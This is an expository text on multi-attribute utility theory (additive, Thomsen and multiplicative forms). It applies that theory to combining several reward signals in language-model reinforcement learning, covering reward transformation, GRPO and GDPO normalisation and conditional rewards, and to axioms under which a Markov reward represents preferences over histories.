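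Fishburn and Wakker illustrate the condition with four goods. Someone who prefers (3, 1, 5, 7) to (4, 1, 6, 7) must also prefer (3, 2, 5, 8) to (4, 2, 6, 8), because the two choices differ only in the amounts of the second and fourth goods, and within each choice those amounts are the same for both options.

If preferences are continuous and more of each good is always better, we only need to show that preferences over each pair of goods do not depend on the amounts of the others, rather than test every possible set of shared goods. With three goods, showing this for two overlapping pairs is enough.

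Suppose the owner is buying a new delivery robot and compares models on running cost, delay and noise. We ask how much more she would pay per trip to get her parcels five minutes sooner, first with a quiet robot and then with a loud one. If she says €2 for the quiet robot and €4 for the loud one, perhaps because a faster delivery ends the noise sooner, no additive function fits her preferences. If she says €2 both times, and her answers also match at other starting costs and delays, we next test whether her trade-off between delay and noise changes with running cost.

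### Debreu's theorem for three or more goods

When at least three goods matter to the chooser and her preferences are continuous, conjoint independence is necessary and sufficient for an additive ranking of sure bundles. In other words, there are functions u₁, …, uₙ, one for each good, such that

x ≽ y exactly when u₁(x₁) + … + uₙ(xₙ) ≥ u₁(y₁) + … + uₙ(yₙ).

In the late nineteenth century, economists usually valued a bundle by adding a utility for each good, although Irving Fisher recognised in 1892 that complements and substitutes could make this impossible. Samuelson's 1940 dissertation, published in 1947, identified the condition for adding utilities, which is that the rate at which a consumer would exchange one good for another must not depend on the amounts of the other goods. Wassily Leontief reached the same result independently in 1947. Both stated it as a condition on a utility function,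 whereas Gérard Debreu's 1960 theorem starts from preferences.

The theorem also puts the utilities of all the goods in a common unit. The owner's and the building manager's utilities had separate units, so rescaling one of them could reverse the ranking of the totals. Here, if adding v₁, …, vₙ ranks bundles the same way as adding u₁, …, uₙ, then vᵢ = a·uᵢ + bᵢ, with the same positive a for every good. We can't rescale one function on its own because the chooser's trade-offs fix how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. The constants bᵢ may differ between goods without changing the ranking, because every bundle includes exactly one level of each good (which may be zero), so all the totals shift by the same amount.

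Continuity is a restrictive assumption, since many attributes have only a few levels. Gonzales (2013), in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, gives the example of medical decisions, which involve money and length of life but also distinct states of health. An attribute is solvable if some level of it can always compensate for a change in the others. If three attributes are solvable, and a technical condition ensures that no attribute is infinitely more important than another, conjoint independence guarantees an additive ranking. This guarantee fails if only two attributes are solvable, even when there are other attributes. Gonzales constructs a counterexample in which the third attribute has two levels.

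If every attribute has finitely many levels, we can reuse the linear programming test for recorded choices, with one unknown number for each level of each attribute instead of one for each outcome.

### The Thomsen condition for two goods

With two goods, conjoint independence requires only that the chooser rank the amounts of each good in the same order whatever she has of the other. Almost any two desirable goods meet this requirement, including printers and ink, so we need a stronger one. The Thomsen condition, which Gonzales states for the two solvable attributes, is that

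if (x₁, z₂) ~ (z₁, y₂) and (z₁, x₂) ~ (y₁, z₂), then (x₁, x₂) ~ (y₁, y₂).

Any additive function satisfies this condition. For such a function, the two indifferences mean that u₁(x₁) + u₂(z₂) = u₁(z₁) + u₂(y₂) and u₁(z₁) + u₂(x₂) = u₁(y₁) + u₂(z₂). If we add these equations and cancel u₁(z₁) and u₂(z₂) from both sides, we get u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) = u₁(y₁) + u₂(y₂).

Gonzales shows how the condition can fail with the function x + y + min{x, y}, which increases with both goods and therefore satisfies conjoint independence. With his amounts multiplied by 20, the comparison runs as follows:

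- (10, 1) and (4, 4) are equally good, at 12 each.
- (4, 8) and (14, 1) are equally good, at 16 each.
- By the Thomsen condition, (10, 8) and (14, 4) should then be equally good, but they are worth 26 and 22.

The product xy passes the test for positive amounts. If x₁z₂ = z₁y₂ and z₁x₂ = y₁z₂, multiplying the equations and cancelling gives x₁x₂ = y₁y₂. This ranking has an additive form because log x + log y increases whenever xy does.

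We could discover the logarithm without knowing the formula. We ask the chooser what amount of the first good, with 1 unit of the second, is as good as (1, 2). She answers 2. For (2, 2) she answers 4, and for (4, 2) she answers 8. Moving from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 each makes up for losing 1 of the 2 units of the second good, so each must add the same amount of value. These amounts, equally spaced in value, form a standard sequence, which gives us u₁ at as many points as we like.

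### Lotteries and additive independence

For lotteries, the basic question is whether the chooser is indifferent between these two, for any levels x and x′ of one good and y and y′ of the other:

- half (x, y), half (x′, y′)
- half (x, y′), half (x′, y)

Both lotteries give each of the levels x, x′, y and y′ a one-half chance. They differ only in which levels occur together. Someone whose utility is a sum of one term per good must be indifferent between them, since the expected value of each term depends only on the probabilities for its own good.

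Suppose a chooser has utility u(x, y) = xy, and each good can be at level 1 or 4. The lottery between (1, 1) and (4, 4) has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 16 = 8.5. The lottery between (1, 4) and (4, 1) has an expected utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. The chooser prefers the first lottery, so her utility under risk is not additive, even though log x + log y ranks all sure bundles correctly.

An exercise in Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, shows how to reduce the number of questions. A planner is uncertain about the cost of a bridge and about how long it will take to build. We keep one combination fixed, say $100 million and 4 years, and vary only the other. If x₀ and y₀ are the fixed levels, indifference implies u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y), and therefore

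u(x, y) = u(x, y₀) + [u(x₀, y) − u(x₀, y₀)].

The first term depends only on cost and the bracket only on time, so we have found the two functions we were looking for.

This shortcut works if every combination of levels is possible. Suppose there are three costs, a, b and c, and three durations, 1, 2 and 3, but only a1, a2, b2, b3, c3 and c1 can occur. No four of these combinations form the pair of lotteries that the 50-50 test needs, so nobody could fail it. We then have to compare an equal chance of a1, b2 and c3 with an equal chance of a2, b3 and c1. These lotteries also give each cost and each duration the same probability, so the planner's utility can be additive only if she is indifferent between them.

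### Why an additive ranking is not enough under risk

Applying an increasing function to every utility leaves the ranking of sure bundles unchanged, but it can change the ranking of lotteries. Only a change of unit or zero, as allowed by the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, preserves both rankings. Taking a logarithm is not such a change, since it makes the gap between 4 and 16 equal to the gap between 1 and 4. The three utility functions below rank sure bundles in the same order.

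| Utility | Half (1, 1), half (4, 4) | Half (1, 4), half (4, 1) | Preferred lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | 8.5 | 4 | (1, 1) or (4, 4) |
| log x + log y | 1.39 | 1.39 | neither |
| −1/(xy) | −0.53 | −0.25 | (1, 4) or (4, 1) |

A chooser with the last utility function wants to avoid having little of both goods and accepts a lower chance of having plenty of both. We could not tell these three people apart by asking about sure bundles, however many questions we asked.

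The same mistake would lead us to choose badly for the owner of the printer. The points 0, 1, 2 and 3 rank her sure bundles correctly. But if we used them as utilities, a 50% chance of getting both goods would be worth 1.5 and the printer 2, so we would choose the printer for her. By her own utilities, the 50% chance is worth 5 and the printer 2.

In their review *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973) treat additive utility for sure bundles and additive expected utility as separate models for this reason. They describe two ways of dealing with risk. We can fit a function to choices between sure bundles and then use lotteries to find the increasing transformation that turns it into a utility function. If the utility function is xy, for example, we would first fit log x + log y and then find from the lotteries that we have to take its exponential. Alternatively, we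 can try to divide the utility function itself into parts.

### The multiplicative form

If additive independence fails, the utility function may still have a simple form. The standard reference is Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which is also the basis for the lecture slides by Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*. Let u₁ and u₂ run from 0 at the worst level of each good to 1 at the best, and let u be 0 when both are at their worst and 1 when both are at their best. The form is

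u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + K·k₁k₂·u₁u₂,

where k₁ is the utility of having the first good at its best and the second at its worst, and k₂ is the reverse. We can find k₁ by asking which chance of the best bundle, with the worst bundle otherwise, is as good as having only the first good at its best.

This form requires mutual utility independence, which means that the chooser's preferences between lotteries over either good don't depend on the level at which the other is fixed. This condition is weaker than additive independence, because the chooser may still care which levels of the two goods occur together.

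To see where the formula comes from, fix the second good at some level y. The utility of the first good must then be a rescaled version of u₁, so it rises in proportion to u₁ from u(worst, y) to u(best, y). By the same condition for the second good, u(worst, y) = k₂u₂(y), and u(best, y) = k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂(y). Putting these together gives

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

The last coefficient has to equal K·k₁k₂, so K = (1 − k₁ − k₂)/(k₁k₂).

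If k₁ = k₂ = 0.2, then K = 0.6/0.04 = 15. Each good alone provides a fifth of the utility of having both, and the remaining three-fifths come from the combination. An even chance of both goods or neither is worth 0.5, while an even chance of getting only the first or only the second is worth 0.2. The function u = xy gives the same values when each good ranges from level 1 to level 4. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it becomes (xy − 1)/15, so (4, 1) and (1, 4) are each worth 3/15 = 0.2, and the two lotteries that scored 8.5 and 4 now score 0.5 and 0.2.

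The goods are complements if K is positive and substitutes if it is negative. If k₁ = k₂ = 0.7, as they might for two copies of a key, K is about −0.82, and the chooser prefers to be sure of one copy. K is 0 exactly when k₁ + k₂ = 1, and utility is then a weighted sum. The size of K is harder to interpret, because it depends on k₁ and k₂ as well as on the share of utility that comes from the combination. If k₁ = k₂ = 0.01, K would be 9,800, though that share would only have risen from 0.6 to 0.98.

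We can test for utility independence by asking a chooser what certain amount of the first good she values as much as an equal chance of 1 or 4 units, and repeating the question with different fixed amounts of the second good. If her utility is u = xy, her answer is always 2.5. If it is u = min{x, y}, her answer is 2.5 when she has 4 units of the second good but 1.5 when she has 2. Because her answer changes with the amount of the second good, the multiplicative form doesn't fit someone who cares only about the scarcer good.

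For more than two goods, the form becomes 1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)…(1 + Kkₙuₙ), with K chosen so that the best bundle has utility 1. Three goods with weights of 0.2 each give K ≈ 2.81. Because a single K applies to every pair, this form can't represent someone for whom printer and ink are complements but two lamps are substitutes. It also can't represent someone for whom printer and ink are complements but the lamp is independent of both.

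In such cases it may help to group the goods. One function can give a value to each combination of printer and ink, and a second function can give a value to the lamp. Adding the two is correct if the owner is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probability to each combination of printer and ink and the same probability of having the lamp. Fishburn proves a general version in which the groups may overlap, so u can be, for instance, a function of the first and second goods plus a function of the second and third.

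### Several reward signals for one answer

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often score each answer on several criteria and add the scores. The criteria correspond to the goods, and a model that answers many prompts produces a lottery over combinations of scores. Because training maximises the expected total, adding the scores is right only if the developers' preferences pass the test for lotteries as well as the test for bundles received with certainty.

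Suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores ranks the first answer higher, by 10 to 8. Multiplying them ranks the second higher, by 16 to 9, and so does taking the minimum, by 4 to 1. If a very unsafe answer is useless however helpful it is, adding the scores gives the wrong ranking.

Changing the weights can't fix this in general. A weight below 0.375 on helpfulness, with the rest on safety, ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1), but it also ranks (1, 9) above (4, 4). The average of (9, 1) and (1, 9) is (5, 5), which scores higher than (4, 4) under any positive weights, so at least one of the two lopsided answers must too.

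To test for additive independence, the developers can imagine two models whose answers are scored for helpfulness and safety. The first model's answers score (9, 9) half the time and (1, 1) otherwise, while the second's score (9, 1) half the time and (1, 9) otherwise. Both models have an average total score of 10. If an answer must be both helpful and safe to be usable, half of the first model's answers are usable but none of the second's are, so the developers should not add these scores. Adding would be reasonable if the two scores measured, for example, the minutes a user saves on two separate tasks, and the developers cared only about the average total time saved.

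How the developers use the scores also matters. If they only pick the best of several answers to a prompt, any function that ranks the answers correctly works, so they would pick the same answer using xy or log x + log y. If they train the model to maximise the expected score, these two functions can produce different models.

### Transforming scores before adding them

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to change each reward model's score so that the sum favours answers that are good on every criterion. Reward models are networks that learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change this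 probability, so only differences between scores have meaning.

Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference answer for each prompt and criterion, and count an answer as good if people would prefer it to the reference. They replace the score r with log σ(r − r_ref), the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, so the sum over criteria is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on all of them.

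In their example, one answer has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two criteria, while another has a 0.45 chance on one and a 0.99 chance on the other. The raw scores add up to about 4.39 for both, so training on their sum favours neither answer. But the first answer has a 0.81 chance of being good on both criteria, and the second has a chance of about 0.45. Training on the transformed sum raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second by a factor of about 1.8.

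The multiplication assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgements on different criteria are statistically independent. This may fail if the criteria overlap. Suppose an answer has a 0.5 chance of being good on each of two criteria. If the judgements always agree, it has a 0.5 chance of being good on both, but the transformed sum implies a chance of 0.25. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, you can't tell from separate reward models how the judgements depend on each other.

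The transformation also reduces the gain from improving an answer that is already good. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes an answer ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. This should make a model less likely to exploit small errors in the reward model's highest scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with weighted sums of raw scores, trying nine weights and reporting the best. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median response on both criteria. The transformed sum won more often, both in reinforcement learning and in selecting the best of up to 191 sampled answers. Its advantage appeared while the trained model was still close to the starting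 model and had little opportunity to exploit the reward model, which suggests that the way the scores were combined made a difference by itself.

A win requires success on both criteria, which favours the transformed sum. That is a fair measure for developers who want both, but it doesn't show that the method is better for those who would accept a trade-off. The larger reward model also learned from the same preference data as the reward models used in training, so it may share some of their errors.

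A sum of logarithms still satisfies additive independence. If half of a model's answers have a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two criteria, and the other half have a 0.1 chance on each, about 41% of its answers are good on both. If every answer instead has a 0.9 chance on one criterion and a 0.1 chance on the other, only 9% are good on both. The expected sum of logarithms is −2.41 in both cases. Wang and colleagues use the logarithm because their training objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by its chance of being good on every criterion (or by a power of that chance, if the penalty has a different weight). Developers who only want the largest share of answers to be good on both criteria should use the product of the two chances as the reward.

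### Normalising each reward separately

Other work changes the scale of each reward during training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

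When there are several rewards, developers usually add them and then normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can discard information about how much better one answer is than another. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better answer now meets both criteria. The paper's method instead normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then normalises over the whole batch of prompts to keep the overall scale stable.

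Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO improves on GRPO when three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so that each answer has a total of 1. With equal weights, both methods give every answer an advantage of 0. GDPO's normalised values are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel when added. Liu and colleagues point out that the separate values differ from 0, but these affect training only if the weights are unequal.

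Normalising each reward separately changes the exchange rate between the rewards, and the new rate depends on how much the sampled answers vary. The rewards are still added, so an answer can still make up for a low score on one with a high score on another. The table shows the advantages of (9, 1) and (4, 4), before batch normalisation, when the group also includes a third answer.

| Third answer | Advantage of (9, 1) | Advantage of (4, 4) |
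|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 0.16 | −0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 0.46 | 1.08 |

Training favours (9, 1) over (4, 4) when the group also contains (1, 9), but favours (4, 4) when it contains (0, 1) instead, because few answers then do well on the second criterion, so a difference there counts for more. No fixed utility function could produce both rankings. A plain sum always ranks (9, 1) higher, and GRPO's normalisation preserves that order within each group.

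Separate normalisation improved several results in the experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Over five runs, the model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also makes the totals 1 and 2 distinguishable, gave 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted outputs.

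In mathematics, where the model was rewarded for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens, GDPO's advantage was less consistent. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.1% of AIME competition problems with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, but GRPO was slightly better on two of the other four benchmarks. Before this training, the model had solved 55.4% of the AIME problems but exceeded the length limit on 86% of its attempts. Both methods reduced that figure to nearly zero but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

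Other researchers adopted the method within months. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the normalised rewards to train a model that answers questions with a search engine, and *APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train a system that rewrites prompts for image generators.

### Paying for one criterion only if another is met

The experiments on mathematics also show that changing the weights can have little effect. To prioritize correct answers, Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong answers barely changed. It clearly rose on AIME only when the weight was 0.25. Staying short is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the model learned to keep its answers short first. In a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training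 steps while correctness temporarily fell.

They then paid the length reward only if the answer was also correct. The totals for a single answer under the two schemes are:

| Answer | Separate rewards | Length reward only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With separate rewards, a short wrong answer is worth as much as a long correct one. Under the conditional scheme, brevity complements correctness. An equal chance of "correct and short" or "wrong and long" is worth 1 under both schemes. An equal chance of "correct and long" or "wrong and short" is also worth 1 with separate rewards, but only 0.5 with the conditional scheme. Dividing the conditional totals by 2 gives k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂, with k₁ = 0.5 for correctness and k₂ = 0 for brevity.

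With GDPO, the conditional reward raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Accuracy also rose on two of the other four benchmarks, stayed the same on one and fell slightly on another. With GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Adjusting the weights also became more useful, since lowering the conditional length reward's weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers on both AIME and MATH, an easier benchmark.

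## What a sum of per-step rewards assumes

The rewards in one run all arrive, like goods that a person owns together, but the tests for separate goods may not tell us when we can add those rewards. The tests mostly assume that any level of one good can occur with any level of another. Steps in time don't combine so freely, since a robot can't take the lift from the lobby unless an earlier step brought the robot there. For this reason, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses stronger conditions than the theorems about separate goods.

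### Rewards that depend on the whole history

A history is the sequence of everything the agent has observed and done so far. If preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h). This utility need not be a sum of values for the separate steps.

We can still divide it into steps. Let a transition t be one step of the run, consisting of an observation and an action, and write h·t for the history h followed by t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility that it makes:

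r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

When we add these rewards over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole run minus the utility of the empty history. We can set the utility of the empty history to 0, so the total equals the utility of the run for any utility function.

Suppose an agent picks two things for Ann, who values shoes and apples as before. It first picks a left shoe or an apple, and then a right shoe or an apple. Her utilities for the four possible runs are:

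| First pick | Then a right shoe | Then an apple |
|---|---|---|
| Left shoe | 10 | 1 |
| Apple | 1 | 2 |

After the first pick, the utility is 0 with a left shoe and 1 with an apple. Picking the right shoe next therefore earns a reward of 10 if the agent already has the left shoe and 0 if it has an apple. Picking an apple second earns 1 in both cases. These rewards add up to the correct totals, but whoever calculates them has to remember the first pick. In a longer task, they might have to remember everything that has happened. Bowling and colleagues note that this may be impossible for an agent or observer with limited memory.

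Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, apply the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem to runs of a fixed length. Preferences over lotteries of complete runs satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a reward on histories whose expected total ranks the lotteries in the same order. The preferences determine the total up to the choice of unit and zero, but not how much each step contributes to it. For Ann, we could also give no reward for the first pick and the whole total (10, 1, 1 or 2) for the second.

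If rewards may depend on the whole history, Sutton's reward hypothesis requires no more than expected utility theory does. It is harder to say when a Markov reward is enough, because a Markov reward can depend only on the latest transition.

### Memorylessness

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider environments in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. In such an environment, they suggest, the current state should also contain everything the agent needs to compare possible futures. Their memorylessness axiom applies to any history τ that ends in a state s, and any lotteries L and M over futures that start from s:

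τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

The past may make the whole run better or worse, but it can't change which of two possible futures is better. This resembles utility independence, with the past and the future in place of two goods.

To see what memorylessness implies, put the same transition t in front of every future. The function u(t·L) then ranks lotteries over futures in the same order as u(L). Since two utility functions that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their unit and zero,

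u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L),

where m(t) is positive. If the empty history has utility 0, r(t) is the utility of t on its own. Each transition therefore needs two numbers, a reward and a multiplier that applies to everything after it. A run of three transitions has the utility r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a lobby through a courtyard or a car park, and then take the lift or a ramp. The courtyard is faster, so it has a reward of 3, but rain there damages the parcel and halves every later reward. The car park has a reward of 2 and leaves later rewards unchanged. From the lobby, the lift has a reward of 6 and the ramp has a reward of 5.

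| Way to the lobby | Then the lift | Then the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 | 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 |
| Car park | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 5 = 7 |

The lift is better than the ramp whichever way the robot came, as memorylessness requires. The courtyard is also better than the car park for the trip to the lobby alone. But combining these better halves, the courtyard and then the lift, gives a run worth 6, while the car park followed by the ramp is worth 7.

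Memorylessness guarantees that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, as long as every policy has a well-defined value. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a task with a reward and a multiplier for each transition an Affine-Reward MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model in reinforcement learning, and in their version of the standard model, every multiplier is 1.

### Additivity

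To get a plain sum of rewards, we need a stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be histories that end in the same state, let L and M be lotteries over futures from that state, and let N and K be any other lotteries. Then

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when the same preference holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that this axiom is hard to interpret. N and K can be read as a way to measure how much better L is than M. If K is better than N, the preference above holds only if L's advantage over M is large enough to make up for K's advantage over N. Replacing τ₁ with τ₂ must never change whether the preference holds, so the past can't affect the size of L's advantage. Memorylessness only prevents the past from changing whether L or M is better.

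The proof that every multiplier is 1 takes a few lines. A fair coin toss between a future τ and the empty future ε is the same lottery whichever side of the coin yields τ. By additivity, we can put t in front of τ in one description of the lottery and in front of ε in the other, and the chooser will still be indifferent:

½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ.

In terms of utilities, this means that r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1 if u(τ) isn't 0.

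We can use the same comparison to test whether a plain sum fits the preferences of the robot's owner. She chooses between two coin tosses. One gives her either the courtyard trip followed by the lift, or no trip. The other gives her either the courtyard trip alone or the lift ride alone. A plain sum would make the two tosses equal, but with the numbers above the first is worth 3 and the second 4.5, so it doesn't fit her preferences. For the car park, both tosses are worth 4.

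A still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, implies that only the first and last states matter. The utility of a run is then φ(end) − φ(start), where φ assigns a value to each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's examples of tasks that satisfy the axiom include chess and freestyle swimming. Figure skating and diving don't satisfy it, because judges score the whole performance.

### Temporal γ-indifference and the Markov Reward Theorem

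Additivity excludes the discount factors that developers often use in training. Bowling and colleagues propose an axiom called temporal γ-indifference, which allows them. For each transition t, there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B over histories,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

When t comes before both A and B, the difference in utility between them is γ(t) times as large as without t. Suppose γ(t) = 1, and a coin toss decides between A and B, with t delaying one of them. The chooser doesn't mind which one t delays, even if she likes A much better than B.

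For an example with discounting, suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 2, and t has a reward of −1 and γ(t) = 0.5. Then t·A is worth 4 and t·B is worth 0. The left mixture is worth ⅔ × 4 + ⅓ × 2 = 10/3, and the right mixture is worth ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 10 = 10/3.

According to the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences satisfy this axiom and the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if and only if they have a utility function with u(ε) = 0 and

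u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

To derive the formula, Bowling and colleagues replace A with a history h and B with the empty history. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). Since u(ε) is 0, defining r(t) as u(t) gives the formula.

The formula covers the usual objectives in reinforcement learning:

- If γ(t) is the same number below 1 for every transition, it gives a discounted return.
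- If γ(t) = 0 for the transition that ends an episode, nothing afterwards counts towards that episode.
- If γ(t) = 1 everywhere, it gives an undiscounted total, which also covers average reward in tasks that never end.

Average reward fits because Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above another if its expected total reward is higher at every step after some point. Suppose one policy loses 50 at the start and then earns 1.1 per step, while another earns 1 per step. The first has the higher total at every step after the 500th, so it ranks higher.

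The table shows how each axiom, added to the original four, restricts the utility function.

| Added axiom | Utility of a run |
|---|---|
| None | Any function of the whole history |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 |
| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(end) − φ(start) |

Memorylessness allows multipliers above 1, which temporal γ-indifference does not. It excludes a multiplier of 0, because all futures would be equally good after such a transition, even if they differed in value before it.

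Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding r and γ from the value of each transition done once and done twice in a row. If t alone is worth r(t) and t twice is worth u(t·t), then γ(t) = u(t·t)/r(t) − 1, provided that r(t) isn't 0.

The same calculation can show that no Markov reward fits. In the earlier doorbell example, the robot's owner values one ring at 1 and two rings also at 1. The formula gives γ(ring) = 0, which would make everything after a ring worth nothing. But she wants the robot to hand over the parcel after ringing, so her preferences violate the axiom unless the robot's observations show that it has already rung.

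### Koopmans and stationary preferences

Economists studied a similar condition long before these papers. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis credits Tjalling Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) with the first axiomatic development of discounted additive utility over time. Under Koopmans's stationarity condition, if two streams of consumption are the same in the first period, removing that period and moving the rest one period earlier doesn't change which stream is better.

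Stationarity resembles memorylessness, but Koopmans considered streams without uncertainty, and the derivation of the multiplier above needs lotteries. Without lotteries, we know only that adding a shared first period leaves the order of the futures unchanged, so it could transform their utilities by any increasing function. A discounted sum requires further conditions.

These economic models usually also assume that consumption in one period doesn't complement consumption in another. Pitis considers this too restrictive for reinforcement learning, where an early action is often valuable only because of a later one. The discounted sum also has little empirical support as a model of human behaviour, according to a 2002 review by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue.

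### Why no Markov reward fits the two picks

Ann's preferences about shoes and apples satisfy the four axioms, since we can use her utilities to calculate an expected utility for any lottery over the four runs. But suppose that the state at the second pick doesn't show what the agent picked first. Let d be the reward for picking a right shoe minus the reward for picking an apple at that point. A Markov reward would have to satisfy

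- γ(left shoe) × d = 10 − 1 = 9
- γ(apple) × d = 1 − 2 = −1.

If discounts can't be negative, the first equation requires d to be positive and the second requires it to be negative. No combination of rewards and non-negative discounts can therefore satisfy both, even if the discount depends on the first pick and the rewards depend on the time step. Ann prefers the right shoe to the apple only if she already has the left shoe, so her preferences violate memorylessness.

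A Markov reward can still lead the agent to the best run. With a reward of 1 for each shoe and 0 for each apple, the agent will pick the left shoe and then the right one. But this reward misranks the other runs, because it puts the two apples last, with a total of 0, while Ann ranks them second.

The wrong ranking affects the agent's behaviour when the agent can't control its first pick. Suppose the left shoe is out of stock half the time, and the agent then has to take an apple first. If its second pick is always the right shoe, its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5. If its second pick is always an apple, its expected utility is 1.5. Basing the second pick on the first would give ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6, but under a Markov reward the agent has no reason to do so.

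State augmentation solves the problem. We only need to add one fact to the state, namely whether the agent holds a left shoe. The rewards are then:

| Pick | No left shoe held | Left shoe held |
|---|---|---|
| Left shoe (first pick) | 0 | not available |
| Apple | 1 | 1 |
| Right shoe (second pick) | 0 | 10 |

With no discounting, the four runs have returns of 10, 1, 1 and 2, which are the values Ann gives them. The rewards are the same as the earlier history-dependent ones, but the agent no longer needs the rest of the history to calculate them.

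Bowling and colleagues allow a designer to observe more than the agent does and to calculate rewards from those observations. If only the designer knows about the left shoe, the rewards will still give every run the correct score. But an agent that can neither see nor remember its first pick must make the same second pick in both cases, so it can't do better than 5.5.

### Pitis's argument against a fixed discount

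Most training objectives use the same discount factor at every step. Pitis shows with an example that this is too narrow even for preferences that a Markov reward can represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

Going down to the low path as quickly as possible is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one. If the agent first takes one more step along its current path, these values fall to 60 and 70. With a fixed discount γ, the reward for one step must therefore be 60 − 70γ on the high path and 70 − 80γ on the middle path. The middle path's reward is greater by 10(1 − γ), so staying on it forever must be better than staying on the high path forever. With γ = 0.9, for example, the middle path would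 be worth −20 and the high path −30. This contradicts the original values, which were 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path.

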